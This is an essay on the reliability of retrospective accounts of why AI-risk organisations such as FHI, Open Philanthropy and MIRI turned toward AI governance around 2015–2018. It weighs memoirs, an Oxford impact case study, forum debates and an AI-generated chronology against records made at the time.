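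We can infer very little from people not giving money or a persuasive colleague as their reason, because we would expect them to leave these out whether or not they were decisive. No applicant would write that a policy centre seemed a good idea because somebody was paying for one, and few researchers would say in a paper that they had changed subject because a persuasive colleague arrived. But an applicant could have mentioned the rising cost of computation without embarrassment, and doing so would have made the case for governance look more urgent. Hardly anyone mentioned it before 2018, which is fairly good evidence that it was not what had persuaded them.

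## How far can participants' later accounts be trusted?

Grant proposals and papers from 2015 to 2018 leave out much that their writers would have found awkward to print, such as a donor's hint or a colleague's influence. People looking back can be franker, but they also know which programmes succeeded and which ideas became respectable, and this knowledge can change what they remember. The best-known example of this is hindsight bias. After people learn how something turned out, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was and to remember having expected it.

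### What people remember well

Golden (1992), in *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, tested how accurately chief executives remembered their firms' strategies. The executives described their current strategies, and two years later they were asked to recall what those strategies had been. In 58% of cases the recollection disagreed with the earlier report, which Golden had validated. The errors seemed systematic, and Golden suggests that the executives had either forgotten or wanted to make their past behaviour look better.

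Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997), in *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, reexamined Golden's study and found the situation less dire. They conclude that researchers can use retrospective reports if the measure is reliable (it gives the same result when repeated) and valid (it captures what the researcher wants to know). A poor measure can produce disagreement even when nobody has forgotten anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that executives choose among four types of strategy, picking the right type 70% of the time and each wrong type 10% of the time. Two such answers agree with probability 0.7² + 3 × 0.1², or 52%, so 48% of pairs would disagree through carelessness alone. If validation had ensured that every first answer was correct, 30% would still disagree.

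The question "Why did your institute take up governance?" is worse than most survey questions because people can mean many different things by "take up."

Plain facts, such as where someone worked, are easier to recall accurately. *Can Retrospective Reports Provide Accurate Job History Information?* compares older adults' memories of their careers with what they had told a long-running survey at the time. The two agreed on whether someone had been working in about 83% of cases. Some of that agreement is due to chance. If 70% of people had jobs, and everyone answered at random in the same proportion, 58% of the answers would match. Recall was worse for jobs from longer ago, for short or part-time jobs, and for people who had held many jobs. So former colleagues can probably tell us reliably that Miles Brundage worked at FHI in 2016. They are more likely to be wrong about the earliest governance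 work, since volunteers did much of it part-time.

People tend to remember their past opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. In *Productivity and stress recollection inaccuracy*, people working from home rated themselves, and later gave both a new rating and their memory of the old one. Where the old and new ratings differed, the remembered rating was usually closer to the new one, for every factor in the questionnaire. If memories of AI strategy behave the same way, people who now think governance is essential will remember reaching that view earlier than they did. The change would then look more gradual than it was, which would favour the explanation that there was no turn. Storytelling has the opposite effect of making the change look more sudden, because a single turning point makes a better story than ten years of gradual change.

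### Four accounts

Holden Karnofsky wrote the earliest of the main accounts, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, in September 2016. The University of Oxford prepared its case study for the national research assessment around the end of 2020. Sandberg published his history of FHI in 2024, the year the institute closed. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Wei Dai reopened an argument he had been having with MIRI since 2004, and people who had known MIRI for years added their own memories.

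| Account | Years after the events | Reason for writing | Main claim about causes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karnofsky, 2016 | 1–3 | To explain a change of mind that affected his grants | The reception of Bostrom's book moved him most |
| University of Oxford, about 2020 | 3–6 | To show assessors that research had effects outside academia | Bostrom's book and FHI's research changed opinion, policy and funding |
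| Sandberg, 2024 | 7–10 | To record what FHI did and learned | Technical safety might not be enough, and deep learning made governance pressing |
| Dai and others, 2025 | About 12 | To settle whether MIRI's old plan was a good one | None agreed, because they dispute what the plan was |

Golden's executives had to think back only two years. Of these four accounts, only Karnofsky's comes close to that.

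### The book and its reception

Karnofsky's essay is the most trustworthy of the four, mainly because he checks his memory against his own earlier writing. He qualifies his account of his first reaction to AI risk, in 2007, with "as I recall", then links to a 2011 document as the best statement of what he believed in those years. He knew of only two earlier public texts about his views, and found them vaguer but broadly consistent with the 2011 document.

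He explains that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's arguments, so at first he assumed that experts had good objections and had not bothered to publish them. By 2012 he guessed that the main objection was that AI systems would work as tools that give people information rather than as agents that pursue goals. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. He began to suspect that their colleagues were not interested in MIRI's subject but had no concrete reasons to dismiss it.

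The reception of *Superintelligence*, not its arguments, then changed Karnofsky's mind. He had skimmed the book before it came out, found its message much like MIRI's but clearer and more careful, and expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem. Karnofsky found the criticisms of the book unconvincing, and he saw no AI researcher make his own argument about tools. He calls this his most dramatic update, and the Puerto Rico conference another major one. The book's reception therefore removed an objection about experts for the man who ran the field's largest funder. That effect is narrower than persuasion, and it was possible only for someone who held the objection.

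His own records make the change look less sudden than he remembers. In June 2014, shortly before the book was published, he wrote, in a passage he later quotes himself, that the lack of work on AI risk was probably not justified and that he hoped to make the cause a priority if he was right. He may have skimmed the book by then, but he could not have seen how people would receive it.

Karnofsky also gives some credit to technical progress. Excitement about deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, persuaded him that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that people might be unable to see how such systems work. Both are reasons to fear losing control of AI. When he explains why he changed his mind about AI, he doesn't mention the cost of computation or say why anyone should work on policy. The essay is good evidence about why Open Philanthropy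 took up AI risk, but weak evidence about why it later paid for governance.

Oxford had to give a simpler account because the form allows only about 750 words for the details of a project's impact. A university does well by showing that its research influenced officials and donors, and gains nothing by mentioning influence in the other direction. So we can't conclude from Oxford's silence that donors had no part in steering FHI toward policy.

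Some of Oxford's figures are also weaker evidence than they appear to be. Oxford reports that *Superintelligence* reached more than seven million people, but it also lists 4.8 million views of Bostrom's talk on TED's website and 2.2 million on YouTube, which add up to seven million. One person can account for several views, and watching a talk is different from reading a book. Oxford also cites the $114.8 million that Open Philanthropy had committed to AI risk since 2015, some of which went to FHI, as an example of funding that the book helped to bring in.

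For the book's influence on Open Philanthropy, Oxford relies on the funder's 2015 overview of AI risk, the published summary of Karnofsky's essay, and an October 2020 email from one of the funder's programme officers. Oxford's account is therefore barely independent of Karnofsky's on this point. In the email, the officer calls FHI an "invaluable pioneer", which is roughly the praise to expect from anyone writing to help a group they had funded generously. The officer also credits Bostrom's older "astronomical waste" argument, that reducing the risk of human extinction matters enormously because the future could be so large. Karnofsky recalls that people he began meeting in 2007 pointed him to this argument, so that part of Bostrom's influence predates the book by years.

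Oxford credits the book with bringing money and interest only to *technical* AI safety. It connects the book to governance through ideas: the book raised questions about international races that required political scientists, and one of GovAI's 2020 proposals extended an economic concept from it. Oxford would have gained by crediting the book with governance funding too, so the fact that it didn't counts a little against the view that the book brought in the money for the governance turn.

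### One author, two causes

Sandberg warns at the start that his text is something like an oral history, neither unbiased nor complete, and he expects that colleagues would emphasize different things. His own research was mostly on subjects like brain emulation, human enhancement and the far future, so he saw the governance work from nearby but did not run it.

He explains that work twice, 23 pages apart. In his history of the institute, he writes that FHI took up governance because it became clear that solving technical safety might not be enough. In his chapter on AI governance, he writes that the questions became more pressing because the deep-learning revolution was under way and people could see the shape of AI progress more clearly. These explanations are compatible, since the first could be why FHI chose governance and the second why it did so in the 2010s. But he doesn't say who at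 FHI had either reason in mind, or in which year.

Of Sandberg's two explanations, the one about deep learning is more doubtful. By 2024, ChatGPT had made it hard to think about AI governance without thinking of deep learning. In the texts from 2015 to 2018, people mostly cited progress in deep learning as a reason for AI-risk research of every kind. Sandberg's other explanation fits those texts better.

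Sandberg's mistakes about dates make the story neater. He dates both the publication of FHI's first governance agenda and the launch of GovAI to 2017, although his own footnote dates the agenda to 2018. Only the agenda's first draft was from 2017. Putting everything in one year makes 13 months of drafting and setting up look like a single founding moment. He also dates Bostrom's paper on openness to 2017, when a journal published it, although Bostrom had finished it in April 2016.

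He is also inconsistent about AI's place in FHI's early years. In one chapter, he writes that AI has been a major focus "since the earliest days". In another, he writes that FHI at first concentrated on the ethics of human enhancement, that AI safety became a major focus around 2010, and that the January 2011 conference marked the start of a pivot. The second account is probably right, since it includes events we can date. In the first, he seems to be remembering the early years as more like the present than they were.

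### What was MIRI's plan?

Dai thinks MIRI's plan of about 2013 was a bad one because a small team would have had to settle hard philosophical questions by itself and find every hidden safety problem. Success would also have given the team power that most of the world would never have agreed to. He first described the plan as building a Friendly AI that would take over the world, then changed this to a "world-altering" Friendly AI after discussing the wording with two other participants. He says the plan was common knowledge on the forum twelve years earlier, but that proving it existed now takes hard-to-find evidence.

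The date matters because, if the plan survived until 2013, the turn to governance could partly have been a move away from it. SIAI's change of mission in 2007 doesn't show that the plan had been dropped, because the new wording still included developing a safe, self-modifying general AI. In early 2013 Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky agreed on softer wording for MIRI's bylaws, under which MIRI would build such a system only "as necessary".

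The comments in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* mix memories with older texts and a machine-written summary:

| Item in the discussion | Kind of evidence | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dai's description of the plan | Recollection by a critic, with a quotation from his own 2004 text | MIRI still meant to build a Friendly AI in about 2013 |
| Habryka, who spent hours a week with MIRI researchers for about ten years | Recollection, mostly of the later period | The plan was research, building a field, and helping key decision-makers think better |
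| Jessica (username jessicata) | Recollection of conversations at MIRI | Staff discussed what a more limited AI could do to make the world safe |
| An unnamed participant | Recollection, with doubts about the date | MIRI switched to the more limited AI around 2016 |
| A video of Yudkowsky, online by 2011 | Record from 2011 or earlier | SIAI would build a Friendly AI because somebody had to |
| A chronology by the AI search service Perplexity | Machine-written summary | Nothing beyond its sources |

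The recollections conflict less than the participants' tone suggests, because they cover different years and different people. Dai recalls his arguments with Yudkowsky more than twelve years earlier, while Habryka came to know MIRI afterwards. Dai guesses that people at MIRI had different intentions, and that Yudkowsky was both the most eager to help build such a system and the most powerful person there. MIRI's published plans of 2013 and 2014 don't show whether it meant to build the system or to advise whoever did, because they concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI, which would be the sensible first step in either case.

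Karnofsky, a critic of MIRI in the years before his 2012 critique, is a useful outside witness. In 2016 he recalled that MIRI's staff in those years seemed to think they might build human-level AI themselves, well ahead of anyone else. He admits that the critique left this out, so no earlier text confirms it, but his memory agrees with the video, and he wrote it down nine years before Dai's discussion. The best evidence for 2013 itself is a passage that Jessica found and Dai quotes, in which Muehlhauser wrote that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, or a functional equivalent, creating Friendly AI. So Yudkowsky, at least, seems to have kept the ambition until then, although the bylaws had made it a fallback.

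Habryka's version of the strategy includes improving the thinking of the people who will make high-stakes decisions about AI, which sounds a little like governance. MIRI's June 2014 plan has no such item. He may be referring to Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, where he says he picked up the strategy. But MIRI had made policy its priority two years before he wrote, and that later change could have affected how he remembered the earlier strategy.

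Reading the old texts changed some minds. After going back to discussions that Dai had linked, Habryka was more convinced that there had been a real debate about whether to build a Friendly AI directly. Another participant was surprised by a passage they had almost certainly read years before, in which Yudkowsky considered enhancing human intelligence as an alternative.

### A chronology from no one's memory

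Partway through the discussion, a participant asked Perplexity for a history of MIRI's strategy and posted the result, commenting that it seemed pretty good. The history is long, confident in tone and full of dates. It quotes and links to many original documents, so it is useful for finding them. But nobody who was at MIRI wrote it, and it can't confirm anyone's memory.

Its mistakes show how errors get into histories of this kind and then spread.

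- *It uses the discussion as evidence for itself.* The request told the system to start from Dai's post and the comments. The chronology then lists Dai's post among its evidence that the plan he described was real.
- *It drops people's doubts.* One participant thought that MIRI had switched plans around 2016 but was not confident of the date. In the system's second answer, "internal consensus solidifies" in 2016, and it names two people as examples without evidence that either thought so that year.
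- *It treats the first trace as the beginning.* Yudkowsky created a web page about the more limited kind of AI on 9 June 2015. The system calls this a smoking gun and makes it the idea's date of origin. But the page proves only that the idea existed by then. Yudkowsky could have had it for years, and describing an idea is different from adopting it as a plan.
- *It supplies a cause.* The system thinks that *Superintelligence* probably triggered the change. Its main evidence is that Yudkowsky's page compares the idea to one of Bostrom's categories, which shows that he had read the book or knew its terms.

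The request asked for the specific dates on which MIRI's strategy changed, which made an answer describing a gradual change unlikely. The first answer gives November 2017 as the clear turning point for the more limited plan, and the second changes this to mid-2015. The participant summed this up for everyone else as "very likely 2014 or 2015".

Anyone who searches for MIRI's history can now find that conclusion on the forum and on a second site that republishes its posts. Another AI system could read it and produce a new chronology that agrees with the old one, and readers would then see two sources for what began as one guess. The guess about Bostrom's book could likewise come to be treated as evidence for the book explanation. Mistakes in handmade timelines can also spread this way, since the chronology relies on Rice's timeline of MIRI and would repeat any error in it.

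Better systems will make fewer of these mistakes, but they still can't turn one person's memory into two independent accounts. A historian should follow the links to the original documents, cite those, and not count the chronology as a separate source.

### Ways to check a recollection

An admission that reflects badly on the speaker deserves extra weight. Karnofsky admits that for years he misjudged a problem that he later made his organisation's priority, and Sandberg admits that FHI neglected university politics. But Karnofsky's admission also helps him persuade, since a reluctant convert sounds more convincing than someone who always believed. Sandberg's offers lessons from FHI's mistakes to readers who may want to start their own institutes.

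None of the four accounts contains the admission that would be most useful for explaining the governance turn, a researcher saying that FHI took up policy because somebody was paying for it. The closest is an old forum comment, apparently by someone at FHI, that Sandberg quotes in a footnote. Like Sandberg, the commenter says that a lack of unrestricted money had pushed FHI into some less relevant work. The comment was partly an appeal to private donors, so it too partly served FHI's interests. But it shows that funders had shaped FHI's choice of subjects before, which makes it easier to believe that FLI's call for policy centres did so in 2015.

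There are few independent witnesses. Karnofsky, Oxford and Sandberg agree that *Superintelligence* mattered, but Oxford relies on Karnofsky, Sandberg was Bostrom's colleague for most of FHI's existence, and Karnofsky's organisation became FHI's largest funder. Musk's public recommendation of the book, which Oxford quotes, is better evidence than another colleague's memory because it was made and dated at the time. Anyone can check whether he posted it before he gave FLI its money.

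Archived web pages can also correct a memory, if they are specific enough. Sandberg quotes FHI's statements of purpose from 2005 to 2020, which he found in old copies of its website. He concludes that FHI was always interested in making its research relevant to policy where possible, but none of the statements he quotes mentions AI, governance or policy. They are so general, with phrases like "big picture questions for humanity", that they would probably have read the same with or without a governance turn. An archived page about one programme is more informative. The web address of FHI's page on SAIRC still contained "strategic-centre-for-artificial-intelligence-policy" in April 2024, years after the centre had dropped "policy" from its name.

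EGOS (2014), a set of slides from a conference on organisational research, explains that historians usually prefer documents from the time to interviews. Without archives, it is easy to take what people say at face value. But the slides also point out that people choose what to record, so minutes may give the main points of a meeting and leave out the discussion that explains them. Interviews and memoirs are still needed to fill those gaps.

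Private messages are often the best check on later accounts, because their writers were not addressing historians or donors. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one person described Facebook exchanges from around 2016 to 2018 with Yudkowsky and another member of MIRI's staff. In January 2026, after digging up the old messages, the commenter added a correction saying that they had misremembered important details and asking readers to treat the original comment as unreliable. Most of the recollections in Dai's discussion have not been checked this way.

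FHI probably has, or had, records that could be used to check these accounts. Sandberg quotes from a strategy meeting in 2011 and from a suggestion in 2014 about how FHI should describe its purpose, so somebody may have kept notes. Notes from 2014 about a policy centre would show that FHI wanted one before FLI offered the money.

Courts can force people to produce records they would never have published. Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman and OpenAI went to trial in 2026, and emails from 2015 about OpenAI's founding are obvious exhibits. They would be far better evidence than what either man says now, but each side chooses exhibits to help it win. A historian would also need to read the word "governance" carefully, because in an email about founding a company it usually means who sits on the board. Emails between Musk and FLI in the weeks before his January 2015 gift would be the most useful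 for dating the governance turn. They could show whether he asked for policy research or FLI's organisers added it, but they have little to do with a dispute about OpenAI.

### Missing witnesses

All four accounts come from people who stayed close to these groups or from institutions with a stake in them. Sandberg estimates that FHI offered an extension to perhaps 30% of the people it hired on short contracts. He says other former FHI staff gave him input, but not how many of them had left early. If some of those who left disliked the move toward AI or governance, a history told by those who stayed will make the change look more widely supported than it was.

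An account from Oxford's philosophy faculty is also missing. Sandberg blames the faculty's bureaucracy for FHI's slow decline, and the faculty would surely describe it differently. Its version matters because Sandberg also says that it was nearly impossible to hire senior people whose home discipline belonged to another faculty. Political science does, so if he is right, FHI could have wanted a political scientist for years before Dafoe arrived, and the delay would reflect university rules much more than FHI's priorities.

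Rejected applicants could describe what FHI was looking for. Sandberg recalls that there was a lot of interest in its jobs, but that candidates often seemed too focused on narrow topics. A rejected applicant with a narrow background in arms control or technology law might remember their interview as a sign that FHI didn't yet want policy experts.

The more than 250 proposals that FLI rejected in 2015 would be more useful still, because they recorded applicants' ideas at the time and so would be better evidence than anyone's memory. If many of them asked for a policy centre, interest in governance was already widespread and SAIRC was simply the proposal that won. If hardly any did, the idea belonged to a few people around FLI and FHI.

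Scholars outside these groups who already worked on the law and politics of AI could say whether anyone from FHI or FLI contacted them before 2015. Dafoe wrote in 2018 that scholars had hardly looked at AI governance. People such as Peter Asaro and Heather Roff, whose work on liability and weapons FLI funded in 2015, might reply that they had been looking at parts of it for some time before the AI-risk groups did.
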